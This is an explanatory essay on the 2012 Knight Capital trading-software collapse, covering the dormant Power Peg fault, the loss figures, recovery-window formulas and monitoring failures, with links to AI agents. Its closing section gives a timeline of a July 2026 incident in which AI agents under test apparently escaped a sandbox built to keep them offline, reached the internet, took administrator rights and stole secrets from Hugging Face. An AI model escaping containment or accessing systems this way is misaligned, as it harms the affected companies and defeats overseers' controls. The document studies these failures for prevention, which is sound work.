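# Recovery Windows for Machine-Speed Errors: Lessons from the Knight Capital Collapse

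## What happened at Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital Group was a US broker and market maker based in Jersey City, New Jersey. On the morning of 1 August 2012, a fault in its trading software sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock exchanges for about 45 minutes before the firm stopped it. Knight lost more than $440 million and survived only because a group of investors put in new capital within the week. Writers on software and artificial intelligence still use the case as an example of a machine making errors faster than people can stop them.

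A market maker offers to buy and sell shares at prices it quotes, trading with its own money and earning the small difference between the two prices. Automated models did the vast majority of this work at Knight, according to Knight Capital Group's annual report for 2012 (*Form 10-K*). Much of the business came from retail brokers, so when a private investor placed an order with TD Ameritrade or E-Trade, Knight could be on the other side of the trade. *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012) cites a data company's estimate that Knight was responsible for 11 percent of all trading in US shares between January and May 2012.

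The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) opened a formal investigation at the end of August 2012 and settled with Knight in October 2013. The settlement document, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), contains the most detailed official account of the events of 1 August. According to the document, Knight accounted for about a tenth of US share trading in 2011 and 2012.

The fault lay in SMARS, Knight's order router, which generally accounted for one percent or more of all trading in listed US shares. An order router is software that sends a broker's buy and sell orders to exchanges. It splits a customer's order, called the parent order, into smaller child orders because a single exchange may not have enough shares on offer at a good price. To buy 1,000 shares, for example, the router might send a child order for 300 to one exchange and another for 500 elsewhere, then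 send more for the remaining 200. Each completed trade is called an execution, and some part of the system has to keep a running total of the executed shares so that the router stops at 1,000.

SMARS did all of this as an automated operator, a system that takes consequential actions, in this case sending child orders, without a person approving each one.

### How the fault built up

In 2003 Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg, but the code stayed on the servers, where an order could still activate it. Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the executed shares and stopped the child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code to use it in another application. After the move, Power Peg would keep sending child orders even when the parent order was full. Knight did not retest Power Peg, and the defect lay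 dormant for seven years.

On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was due to open its Retail Liquidity Program, a pilot scheme for trading private investors' orders. The SEC had approved the programme on 3 July, only four weeks before the launch. Gandel (2012), in *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes*, reported that the new system was partly meant to take business away from Knight. To let its customers take part, Knight had to change SMARS.

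Knight's engineers wrote new code to replace the unused Power Peg code. Orders in Knight's system carried flags, yes-or-no markers that switched on a particular treatment, and the engineers reused Power Peg's old flag to switch on the new code. This was safe only if the new code replaced the old on every server, because the flag would start Power Peg on any server that still had the old code.

From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on SMARS's eight servers in stages, covering a limited number each day. One technician did not copy it to the eighth server. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation, and nobody noticed the omission. The SEC judged that a double-check could have found the missed server and prevented the incident, and that a retest in 2005 could have exposed the disconnected counter.

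None of these decisions did damage by itself. Dead code is harmless until something activates it, and a reused flag is harmless on a server where it has only one meaning. The dangerous combination existed on only one of the eight servers, so a trial of the new programme on any of the other seven would have found no fault.

### Forty-five minutes of trading

Before the market opened that morning, Knight staff received 97 automatic e-mails that referred to an error in SMARS, but nobody acted on them.

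When trading began at 9:30, seven servers processed the orders for the new programme correctly. On the eighth, orders with the reused flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders to fill each parent order. Without its counter, it kept sending them in rapid sequence after the parent order was full. Another part of Knight's order-handling system had registered that the parent orders were complete, but that information did not reach SMARS. While the system was still trading, Knight's staff searched for the cause and removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

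Power Peg processed 212 small parent orders from customers. From these, Knight obtained over 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares, in 45 minutes. That is roughly 19,000 executions per customer order, with about 100 shares per execution, and an average of some 1,500 executions a second.

In 75 of the stocks, Knight's executions made up more than 20 percent of the trading volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5 percent. In 37 of those 75, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10 percent. Shares in Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the night before, rose above $14 (Wagner 2012, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*, Associated Press). Other traders in these stocks got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have, depending on which side of the trade they were on.

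When the orders stopped, Knight had a net long position (shares it owned) of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and a net short position (shares it had sold without owning and would have to buy) of about $3.15 billion in 74 stocks. The total of $6.65 billion was more than four times the firm's equity at the end of June, which was about $1.5 billion (Knight Capital Group, *Form 10-Q*, 2012).

Knight's long and short positions were of similar size, so a general rise or fall in the market would have cost it comparatively little. Its losses came from price changes in individual stocks. Knight had driven up the prices of the shares it was buying, and Popper reported that the losses appear to have arisen when it had to sell those overvalued shares for less. On the short side, Knight would have sold shares at prices it had pushed down and then bought them back at higher ones. By the next morning it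 had traded out of the entire position.

### Why the figures differ

Published figures for the loss range from $440 million to $468 million, depending on when they were calculated and what they include.

On 2 August Knight Capital Group (2012) announced a realised pre-tax loss of "approximately $440 million". Most headlines used this number, and *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a paper on how developers of advanced AI models should respond to incidents, still gives it. Knight Capital's (2012) third-quarter results, published in October, put the trading loss at $457.6 million and added $3.5 million in professional fees, for a total of $461.1 million. WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results* treated this total as replacing the earlier estimate. The annual report raised the total to $468.1 million by including legal and professional costs for the whole year.

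The SEC gives a loss of "over $460 million" and attributes all of it to the unwanted positions. Knight's own figure for the trades alone is slightly lower, at $457.6 million, and is the best number for the trading loss. The SEC most likely used the October total, which includes fees, and "more than $460 million" is a fair description of that broader cost. Knight's first estimate was $440 million, which it revised within three months.

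In his press report, Wagner attributed a much larger loss, $764.3 million for the quarter, to the software fault. Besides the trading loss, that figure includes a $143.0 million write-down of goodwill and other intangible assets and a $373.4 million "deemed dividend", an accounting entry that reflects how cheaply the rescuers could buy Knight's shares. Knight paid out no cash for either the write-down or the deemed dividend.

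Sources also disagree about whether Knight sent four million orders or obtained four million executions. In its formal order, the SEC found that SMARS sent "millions" of child orders and obtained over 4 million executions. In a press release the same day, the SEC (2013) said the router sent "more than 4 million orders". The two quantities differ because a single order can produce several executions if several sellers fill it, or none if nobody trades against it. The SEC gave no exact count of the orders. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of how trading programs built on large language models fail, repeats the press-release version, while *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) follows the formal order. "Over 4 million executions" is the version to use, since the order is the formal finding and the press release is a summary of it.

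### Rescue, merger and penalty

The loss was about 30 percent of Knight's equity at the end of June, but more than the $364.8 million in cash it held then. A market maker also cannot work without the trust of the brokers who send it orders and the firms that lend to it. Knight's shares fell 32 percent on Wednesday, the day of the accident, and another 63 percent on Thursday, to $2.58.

On 2 August Knight said that its brokerage subsidiaries fully complied with the rules on minimum capital. The SEC later found that the event had caused "significant net capital problems". On 5 August the firm's auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, wrote that the loss raised substantial doubt about Knight's ability to continue in business. Knight Capital Group's *Financial Statements and Supplementary Data*, filed on 6 August, attributes this doubt to fewer customer orders, pressure on the firm's available cash,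 a severely weakened capital base, and a loss of confidence among customers and trading partners.

On 5 August Knight agreed to a rescue by a group of investors that included Jefferies, Blackstone, Getco, Stephens, Stifel Nicolaus and TD Ameritrade. The group would buy $400 million of convertible preferred stock, which could be exchanged for ordinary shares at $1.50 each, well below the market price. At that rate the investors could receive about 267 million shares, against some 98 million already in existence, which gives the 73 percent stake that Wagner reported and leaves existing shareholders with about a quarter of the firm. After fees and costs, Knight received $359.5 million. It also had to give up control of its operations on the floor of the NYSE, and three new directors joined its board.

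According to Knight Capital Group, the volume of client orders it executed electronically was substantially back to its earlier level by the end of September. But on 19 December 2012 Knight agreed to merge with Getco, an electronic trading firm that had taken part in the rescue. KCG Holdings' *Knight Capital Group And GETCO Complete Merger* (2013) announced that the merger took effect on 1 July 2013 and created a new company. HousingWire's *Knight Capital Group Completes Merger with Getco* gives the original estimate of the deal's value as $1.4 billion, with $3.75 a share for Knight's owners. The shares had closed as high as $12.00 earlier in the quarter of the accident.

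On 16 October 2013, Knight agreed to pay the SEC $12 million, less than 3 percent of what the accident had cost, and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The case was the SEC's first under the market access rule, which requires brokers to keep risk controls on their connection to the exchanges. The SEC also found that Knight had broken rules on short selling, because many of the runaway orders sold shares that Knight had neither borrowed nor arranged to borrow.

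### A second-hand account of the deployment

Engineers often learn the story from retellings, and one of the most detailed differs from the SEC's findings. *The Knight Capital Disaster*, an online essay from 2017 or later, combines public sources with stories from people who worked at Knight. Its writer acknowledges telling the story "second- or third-hand".

In this version, SMARS ran on ten servers. A member of the operations team had written a script that connected to each server in turn and installed the new software. On 27 July one server was down for maintenance and refused the connection. The script skipped it, updated the others and reported success. The server came back from maintenance with the old software. The SEC counted eight servers, described an installation in stages over successive days, and found that a technician did not copy the code to one of them. It did not explain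 why.

A script that failed silently could therefore explain the technician's omission, but the accounts still conflict on the number of servers and the timing of the installation. The essay also puts Knight's positions at $7.65 billion, exactly $1 billion more than the total of the SEC's figures. It claims that the glitch "literally bankrupted the company", although Knight never went bankrupt. It also describes someone flipping a "kill switch" at 10:15, while the SEC recorded only that Knight stopped sending the orders after about 45 minutes.

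Where accounts conflict, the SEC's findings deserve more weight. SEC staff investigated for over a year with the power to demand documents and testimony, and Knight had good reason to object if they had miscounted its servers. However, Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

The essay also gives unconfirmed details that are missing from the SEC's account. It reports that Knight reused an old flag because each order had no space left for new ones. It also reports that Knight successfully tried out the new programme on one live server before the launch, and that this server happened to have the new code. Depending on which version is correct, Knight either had no second person to catch the technician's mistake or trusted an untested script that hid a failure. In either case, a check on the evening of 31 July of what each server was actually running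 would have found the problem.

### The recovery window

Most lessons engineers draw from Knight concern prevention. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, for example, recommends verifying the installation on every machine, deleting dead code, handling alerts with discipline and automatically returning to an earlier version of the software. *Miscomputation in software* (2017), an essay written as a classroom dialogue, raises the problem of recovery. One character cannot believe that Knight needed 45 minutes to turn off the malfunctioning server, and argues that designers should make such errors visible at once and let people intervene quickly. Recovery matters even for a firm with excellent prevention, because some faults will always get through.

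The recovery window is the time between an automated system's first wrong action and the point after which the harm can no longer be undone or absorbed. At Knight, it opened shortly after 9:30, when Power Peg sent its first surplus child order. Because the window opens when the error occurs, any time people take to notice it reduces the time left to respond.

The other end of the window depends on how much of the harm can be undone and how much the firm can bear. Some harm can be undone, as when an exchange cancels a mistaken trade. Other harm is permanent but affordable. A broker whose system buys the wrong shares for a few seconds can usually sell them at a small loss and carry on. Knight could undo very little, since the NYSE cancelled trades in only a handful of stocks, and it had to sell the rest of its positions at a loss. At some point between 9:30 and when the orders stopped, the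 losses exceeded what Knight could bear without outside help.

The case is well suited to studying this interval for several reasons. The SEC established the number of incoming orders and executions, how long the process ran and the resulting positions. The harm was in dollars, so it can be compared directly with what the firm could afford. There was no adversary, and *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* classes Knight as a "robustness failure with no attacker". SMARS, which contained no artificial intelligence, carried out defective instructions exactly and very fast, and the outcome depended on how soon people could stop it.

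The same difficulty now arises with AI agents, programs in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, accounts or other software. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies incidents in which such agents failed the people using them. One category covers cases where people could see that something was going wrong but had too little time to prevent the first harm. Some of these cases arose because nobody had built in a pause for human approval before a consequential step. In others, agents completed such steps faster than anyone could reasonably react.

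## How long a recovery window lasts

The length of a recovery window depends on how fast the harm grows and how much of it the operator can bear. The window is long enough if people can stop the system before it closes. A short formula relates these quantities, and most of its values can be estimated from public figures on Knight.

### Harm rate and response time

The response time, T, runs from the system's first wrong action until the wrong actions cease. It is the sum of five parts:

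T = time to notice + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act + time for the stop to take effect

Noticing ends when someone knows that something is wrong. Diagnosis means finding out which system is at fault and why. Then a person with the authority to stop the system has to decide to stop it, and someone has to carry out the decision. The last part exists because a stop is rarely instant. For example, orders that a router has already sent can still turn into trades after the router has stopped.

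If the system does harm at a steady rate r, the total harm H is:

H = r × T

Let L be the largest harm the operator can bear without outside help. The recovery window closes when H reaches L, so its length is L / r, and the operator recovers only if T is shorter than that. Suppose a shop's software wrongly refunds $500 a minute and the shop can afford to lose $10,000, which gives it a 20-minute window. The shop can recover if staff stop the refunds in 15 minutes, after losing $7,500, but not if they take 30 minutes and lose $15,000.

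Not all five parts need to occur. If a firm is willing to stop a system before it understands the fault, the total does not include time for diagnosis.

The public record shows that Knight's recovery window lasted 45 minutes, but not how long each part took. The SEC's settlement order, *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), gives no times for diagnosing the fault or deciding what to do. *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a post by a web operations engineer on the blog Kitchen Soap, warns against treating the order as a post-mortem, the account engineers write to explain how a failure happened. Any exact division of the 45 minutes would therefore be a guess. But Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced quoted the head of the NYSE in the New York Times as saying that the exchange contacted Knight "within minutes" of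 the opening bell. If so, most of the 45 minutes came after people knew that something was wrong.

### Knight's averages

Forty-five minutes is 2,700 seconds. Dividing Knight's totals by that time gives the average pace of the accident.

| Quantity | Total | Per second | Per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executions | 4 million | 1,500 | 89,000 |
| Shares traded | 397 million | 147,000 | 8.8 million |
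| Unwanted position | $6.65 billion | $2.5 million | $148 million |
| Eventual trading loss | $457.6 million | $170,000 | $10.2 million |

Knight collected the unwanted shares in an internal account with a $2 million position limit, but the limit blocked nothing because Knight had not connected it to the software that sent the orders. At the average pace, the position would have passed the limit in about 0.8 seconds, after some 1,200 executions. Even at a tenth of that pace, it would have taken only eight seconds. The position was changing too fast for a person to read it on a screen and react before the figure was out of date.

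On 1 August 2012, Knight's loss grew by $1 million about every six seconds. Knight had survived smaller losses before. In October 2011 one of its trading desks generated quotes from leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million, according to the SEC. At the August rate, Knight would have lost that much in 44 seconds. In the second quarter of 2012 it lost $35.4 million in Facebook's troubled stock market debut, as Knight Capital Group reported, but still made a small profit for the quarter. At the August rate, that loss would have taken three and a half minutes.

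### How much Knight could bear

L is harder to establish than r because a company's accounts contain several figures that could serve, and for Knight the largest is more than five times the smallest. The amounts below come from Knight Capital Group's quarterly report for 30 June 2012, a month before the accident.

| Possible measure of L | Amount | Time to lose it at Knight's average rate |
|---|---|---|
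| Equity | $1,497 million | 2 hours 27 minutes |
| Equity without goodwill and other intangible assets | $1,064 million | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Cash | $364.8 million | 36 minutes |
| Cash and liquid investments held by the parent company | $293.6 million | 29 minutes |
| Capital above the regulatory minimum | $270.1 million | 27 minutes |

Equity is what would remain for the owners after a company paid its debts. Much of it is in assets that a firm cannot turn into cash in a morning, and some of these, such as goodwill, cannot be sold separately. US rules require a broker to hold a minimum of liquid capital, and one that falls below it may have to restrict its business or stop trading. The last row adds the amounts that two US brokerage subsidiaries, which Knight merged on the same day, held above their minimums ($197.1 million and $73.0 million). The rules also deduct part of the value of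 the shares that a broker holds, so a very large position reduces its liquid capital even before the shares lose value.

Knight needed the rescue even though its equity, which would still have exceeded $1 billion after the loss, should have been enough for it to survive unaided. The loss had also set off a crisis of confidence and a shortage of cash, as Knight Capital Group (2012) wrote in a notice about the deal. L therefore depended partly on how other firms reacted, which the accounts don't measure.

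Knight bore a loss of $35.4 million without help in the spring but could not bear $457.6 million in August, so L lay between those amounts. At the average rate of loss, the recovery window closed between three and a half and 45 minutes after the open. The regulatory capital figure suggests it closed by about 10:00, but that figure was a month old and the constant rate is only an approximation.

Knight had planned for much longer emergencies. It regularly tested whether it had enough cash to survive two weeks of severe stress, in scenarios that included operational failures. According to the quarterly report, the first one to three days were the most critical, because after that management could take effective action. On 1 August the event was over before management could have started any such action.

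### Working backwards to a limit

The formula is more useful to a designer in reverse. If people need time T to stop a system and the operator can bear a harm of L, then the system must not be able to do harm faster than:

r = L / T

If a firm needs ten minutes to stop its trading system and can afford to lose $10 million, its losses must stay below $1 million a minute, about a tenth of Knight's average rate. Knight lost $10 million every 59 seconds on average.

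The same firm could instead shorten T or hold more capital. If it could reliably stop the system within a minute, it could tolerate a harm rate of $10 million a minute, close to Knight's. The professionals Silver-Greenberg and colleagues interviewed expected similar response times. David Lauer, who had worked at a high-speed trading firm until the year before, told them that a response time of even a minute or two would have surprised him. Two minutes at Knight's average rate would have cost about $20 million, less than Knight had lost on Facebook.

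T in this calculation has to be the time people need to stop the system on a bad day. If the firm plans for ten minutes but takes 45, the time Knight took, a system losing its permitted $1 million a minute will cost the firm $45 million, four and a half times what it can bear.

A cap of this kind limits how much harm the system can do in a minute without slowing its reactions. A router can still respond to a price change in a fraction of a millisecond, as its business requires, provided that the orders it sends in any one minute cannot add up to more than the permitted exposure. In practice, nobody can observe the loss directly while it is happening, so the cap has to apply to something visible, such as the size of the unwanted position. Knight's loss became certain only when it had traded out of its positions. It eventually lost about seven cents for each dollar of unwanted position. At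 that ratio, a harm rate of $1 million a minute corresponds to an unwanted position that grows by about $14.5 million a minute.

The inversion also assumes that T stays the same when r falls, which is often false. The exchange noticed the problem on 1 August because the router sent so many orders. At a tenth of that rate, the orders might have looked like a busy morning's trading. If nobody noticed for two hours, a harm rate of $1 million a minute would cost $120 million. A limit on the rate therefore needs to be paired with a limit on the total, which holds however long people take to respond.

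### Where the straight line fails

Knight's real harm rate varied. The New York Times compared trading volume on the NYSE that morning, minute by minute, with the average of the previous seven days (Silver-Greenberg et al.). Volume was 12 percent above the average in the first minute and 116 percent above it by the third. It peaked at 9:58, at about six times the usual level, then fell sharply and was close to normal by 10:15.

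These figures cover every stock on the exchange, so they include other traders, some of whom were probably reacting to Knight. Trading is usually heaviest just after the open, so 12 percent of a very busy minute may still be a large number of shares. The analysis cannot give Knight's own orders for each minute, but it shows that the accident built up over nearly half an hour, and that the average understates the pace in the middle and overstates it at the start.

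Knight may have caused part of the rise itself. When its staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, they increased r while trying to reduce T. The SEC did not record when this happened, so we cannot tell from the volume figures whether it caused the climb towards 9:58.

Prices are a further reason to doubt the straight line, because Knight's orders moved them against it. Suppose that each share a firm buys raises the price by the same small amount k, and that the price returns to its starting point when the buying ends. After Q shares the price has risen by kQ. The firm has paid on average kQ/2 too much for each share, and its loss is:

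kQ²/2

If a stock's price moves in proportion to the number of shares traded, doubling the shares quadruples the loss. Real prices don't follow this pattern exactly, but a large order in a thinly traded stock usually costs more per share than a small one.

The table shows what Knight would have lost by stopping earlier under three assumptions, each scaled so that 45 minutes of trading costs $457.6 million. The first column uses the constant rate. In the second, the harm rate rises linearly from zero at 9:30 to a peak at 9:58, then falls back to zero at 10:15, roughly like the volume. The third combines steady trading with the price effect just described. These figures are illustrative because the data needed for a true reconstruction are not public.

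| Trading stops after | Constant rate | Rate rises and falls | Steady trading, prices move against the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $51 million | $9 million | $6 million |
| 10 minutes | $102 million | $36 million | $23 million |
| 20 minutes | $203 million | $145 million | $90 million |
| 30 minutes | $305 million | $323 million | $203 million |

If either of the last two columns is closer to the truth, Knight lost much less in the first minutes than the average suggests, and stopping early would have saved more. A firm that could bear a $10 million loss would have had five or six minutes to respond, instead of the one minute implied by the constant rate, though ten minutes would still have been too long. But if steady trading had continued for another 45 minutes, the price effect would have brought the loss to about $1.8 billion, more than Knight's equity, compared with $915 million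 at the constant rate.

Knight's loss could still change after the orders stopped, because it still held $6.65 billion of positions. Each further one percent that prices moved against it would have cost another $66.5 million. The formula therefore needs a term for the cost of closing the positions a system has built up by the time it stops.

Finally, L measures only the loss the operator can bear. Other traders who bought at the inflated prices on 1 August also lost money, and Knight's capital did not cover their losses. An operator can therefore stay well inside its own window while doing harm that others cannot bear.

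### Harm done at once

All these versions of the formula assume that harm accumulates, so that a faster response always saves something. Some harm is complete with the first action. An AI agent that e-mails a confidential customer list to a stranger has disclosed it as soon as the message arrives, and an agent that deletes the only copy of a database destroys it with one command. If D is the harm done at once, the total becomes:

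H = D + r × T

When D alone is greater than L, the window has zero length, so no response is fast enough. Speed matters much less here than it did at Knight, because an agent that acts once an hour can delete a database as thoroughly as one that acts a thousand times a second. A cap on the harm rate doesn't prevent this, so the operator can only restrict what a single action may do or check the action before it happens.

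Many errors combine both kinds. If an agent publishes a password on a public web page, this may do no harm at first, but the harm grows for as long as strangers can use the password. Changing the password quickly can still prevent most of the harm.

Reversal makes the window longer. Suppose a bank can recall any payment for 30 minutes after sending it, and a faulty system sends out $1 million a minute in wrong payments. For the first 30 minutes nothing is lost for good. After that, the oldest payments pass out of reach at $1 million a minute, and a bank that can bear $10 million has ten minutes more. Its window is 40 minutes long, provided that it can recall all the remaining payments at once. In general, if each action stays reversible for a time R, the length of the window is:

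R + L / r

For Knight, R was close to zero for almost every trade. For an agent that edits files on a system with nightly backups, R may be days, but the same agent may also send e-mails, for which R is zero. The operator has to work out the window separately for each kind of action the agent can take.

### Wiener's argument

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, described this problem half a century before the accident. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued against the common belief that people can always interfere with a machine because they made it.

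Wiener argued that machines act far faster than people within a limited range of tasks, even when they are no more intelligent. People may eventually be able to understand everything a machine does, but perhaps only long after it has finished, when their criticism no longer matters. He compared this to driving, where the car may already have hit the wall by the time the driver has seen the danger and reacted. To prevent disasters, he argued, human understanding has to keep pace with the machine's performance.

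He concluded that if a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene" before it is complete, people must be sure beforehand that the purpose they have put into the machine is the one they really want. In the formula's terms, T is longer than the window, so people cannot correct the purpose in time.

Wiener was thinking mainly of learning machines, but he added that the same difficulty arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, so his argument also covers a simple router such as SMARS. Knight's case also shows that a correct purpose is not enough. The router was filling customers' orders, as Knight wanted, but the mechanism that should have signaled when it had finished was faulty. When nobody can intervene in time, the operator has to be sure of the whole mechanism as well as its purpose.

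Wiener took the machine's speed as given, but a designer can often choose it. If the harm rate stays below L / T, people have enough time to discover that the purpose was wrong and change it. His conclusion still applies in full to harm that happens all at once, because slowing the machine down doesn't help.

Wiener also saw that slowness is only part of the problem. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, whose owner goes bankrupt from making too many bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. The bottles pile up slowly, and the owner could have halted the factory on any day, but he did not know that he needed to. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which a patient's muscles may be sound but send no signals about the body's position, so the patient cannot stand. Likewise, a working off switch does not help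 people who do not yet know they have a reason to press it.

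## Noticing the error

Knight's systems produced signs of the fault an hour and a half before the market opened, and staff saw other signs within minutes of the open. But no one read the only messages that named the faulty system, and the figures staff checked did not show where the trades were coming from.

### The e-mails before the open

Some of the orders for the NYSE's new programme were for trading before the official open, and SMARS processed these. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff e-mails that referred to SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". By 9:30 it had sent 97, about one every 55 seconds.

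The SEC found that Knight had not designed these messages as system alerts and that staff generally did not review them when they arrived. People read ordinary e-mail when they have time, whereas an alert has to interrupt a particular person who must then act. The wording may also have obscured the problem. Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier, so some recipients may not have known the name, and a reader could easily take "disabled" to mean that nothing was running. The SEC did not report how many such messages arrived on a normal morning, but if there were dozens, another 97 would hardly have stood out.

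The SEC believed that a procedure for monitoring these e-mails could have prevented the accident. The timing supports this, because someone who understood the first e-mail at 8:01 would have had 89 minutes to find the missed server before the market opened, about twice as long as the accident lasted. The e-mails could still have helped after 9:30, because they named the function that was sending the orders, but nobody used them to diagnose the problem.

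### The position monitor

Knight monitored its risk mainly with PMON, which showed the firm's positions after trades had gone through. At the open, senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in the 33 Account, an internal account with a $2 million limit.

PMON raised no automatic alarms, so Knight depended on someone watching it. It did not display the limits either, so that person had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its figures wrong on the morning of the accident. The SEC did not say how long the delays were, but at the accident's average pace, a ten-second delay would have left out about $25 million of positions, twelve times the account's limit.

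Staff could see that something was wrong, but Knight used the account for positions from several sources, so they could not quickly work out what these positions were, which system had produced them, or what to switch off.

### The call from the exchange

The NYSE noticed the problem independently. Its chief executive, Duncan Niederauer, told investors on a conference call that the exchange had contacted Knight within minutes of the open. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported that some Knight employees and exchange officials saw the erratic orders in the first minutes and sent alarmed messages to Knight's managers.

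Niederauer had a reason to make the exchange look good, since the accident happened on the day its programme launched. "Within minutes" could also mean two or ten. But the reporters' sources for the messages included Knight employees, who had less reason to flatter the exchange. Trading volume on the NYSE had also more than doubled by the third minute, so anyone watching the market could see the problem.

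If the call came after five minutes, Knight had by then lost between $6 million and $51 million, depending on which of the three earlier assumptions is right. It had survived losses of $7.5 million and $35.4 million in the previous ten months, so it might well have recovered if trading had stopped then.

Other traders could understand Knight's staff missing the problem for the first minute or so. They were more surprised by what followed, because firms normally watch new software closely on its first day. Howard Tai, a specialist in high-speed trading at the research firm Aite Group, said every firm where he had worked built several warning signals into each trading system.

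### Comparing orders out with orders in

According to the SEC, Knight did not have sufficient controls to monitor what came out of SMARS. Its example of a missing control was a comparison of the orders leaving the router with the orders that had entered it. For each parent order, such a check could apply this rule:

shares already executed + shares in open child orders ≤ size of the parent order

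The rule includes open child orders because they can turn into trades at any moment. It does not add up every child order ever sent, because a router that is working correctly cancels unfilled orders and tries again elsewhere, so the total it sends can exceed the parent order.

One of the 212 parent orders might have been a customer's order to buy 1,000 shares. The SEC described the orders only as small, so the size is an assumption. Knight traded 397 million shares for these orders, an average of 1.87 million each. If every order ran for the full 45 minutes, SMARS traded about 700 shares a second for each one, in lots of about 100. At that rate, ten executions would fill the customer's order in about 1.4 seconds, and the eleventh child order would break the rule and trigger the check.

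A firm might worry that late messages from the exchanges would cause false alarms, and allow some slack. Even a very loose check would have fired early:

| Alarm when executed shares exceed | Time until the alarm | Knight's loss by then, at the constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| The parent order (1,000 shares) | 1.4 seconds | $0.2 million |
| Twice the parent order | 2.9 seconds | $0.5 million |
| Ten times the parent order | 14 seconds | $2.4 million |

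The check has to keep its own count. Power Peg malfunctioned because Knight had moved the counter it relied on, and a check that read the same counter would have failed too.

Knight already had the information it needed to notice the error, because another part of its order-handling system had registered the parent orders as complete. The 33 Account also received executions that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of any parent order. Knight was in effect comparing its executions with its orders, but it recorded the mismatches as positions in that account and had not connected them to an alarm.

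A comparison used only as an alarm doesn't have to delay orders, because it can run on copies of the router's messages while the orders go ahead. It therefore avoids the delay that often leads trading firms to resist extra checks.

The comparison covers only errors in handling customers' orders. The quotes behind Knight's $7.5 million loss in October 2011 came from leftover test data, so there were no customer orders to compare them with. The SEC criticised Knight for making only narrow fixes to the system involved, without considering whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

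### Runaway algorithms at other firms

Knight was one of many firms to lose control of a trading program. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) describes interviews with more than 30 market participants, including technology vendors, exchanges, trading firms, and the clearing brokers financially responsible for their customers' trades. Runaway algorithms were more common than the researchers had expected. Two of the four clearing brokers, two-thirds of the firms that traded with their own money, and every exchange interviewed had experienced at least one.

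The researchers found no clear pattern in the causes. One firm had two incidents, the second because someone introduced a bug while fixing the code behind the first. A few firms said they adapted old code and put it into live trading within minutes.

The sample was small, and the published summary doesn't give the period covered or the number of incidents. The summary therefore shows that runaway algorithms were a familiar problem in the industry, but not how often a typical firm could expect one.

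One exchange told the researchers that it could detect a runaway algorithm that significantly moved prices, but not one that slowly built up positions. Its staff had heard of such cases. For example, a faulty program might buy $10,000 of unwanted shares a minute in a heavily traded stock. It would barely move the price, but would reach a $2 million limit after 200 minutes. To the exchange, these trades would look like those of a large investor, who may spread purchases over a day to avoid moving the price.

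An exchange also sees only part of a firm's business. The Chicago Fed found that at times nobody may have a complete picture of a firm's exposure, because firms trade on several exchanges and may settle through several brokers. Some exchanges sent firms data on their completed trades within microseconds, while others took hours or waited until the end of the day.

Only the firm knows how much it meant to buy, so it is best able to detect slow accumulation. Comparing orders sent with orders received works at any speed, because even one surplus share creates a mismatch, whether it takes a second or a day to appear. An alarm on total position size would also catch a slow error eventually, but one triggered only by sudden changes in price or volume would miss it.

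### The EU's five-second rule

Article 16 of the European Union's Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, adopted in July 2016 and applicable since January 2018, requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to monitor this trading in real time. Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk control function must do the monitoring, and the firm's systems must generate alerts within five seconds of the relevant event.

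In five seconds at its average pace, Knight made about 7,400 trades, took on $12 million of unwanted positions and lost about $850,000. A firm of Knight's size could easily bear that if someone responded to the alert.

The rule lets firms define most of the relevant events and sets no time limit in seconds for the human response, requiring only that firms act "as soon as possible". Knight's monitor would have failed such a rule because it generated no alerts. But Knight's 97 e-mails went out in real time, so requiring speed alone would not have made them useful.

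### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of how well they could attack software, in an environment that OpenAI had designed to keep them off the internet. In August OpenAI published a technical report with a detailed timeline.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' records separately in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not examine OpenAI's investigation, so the times of OpenAI's alerts and containment come from its own account.

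| Date (UTC) | What the agents did | What people detected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Wrote a file to a shared software store | Nothing reported |
| 26 May | Used the store to reach the internet | An OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access and messages between agents at about this time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the store | A monitoring tool reported suspicious network activity |
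| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | An alert led responders to the intrusion, and they took the store offline |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Reached the internet again | Nothing reported |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Obtained the first secrets from Hugging Face's live systems | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access by 13 July |
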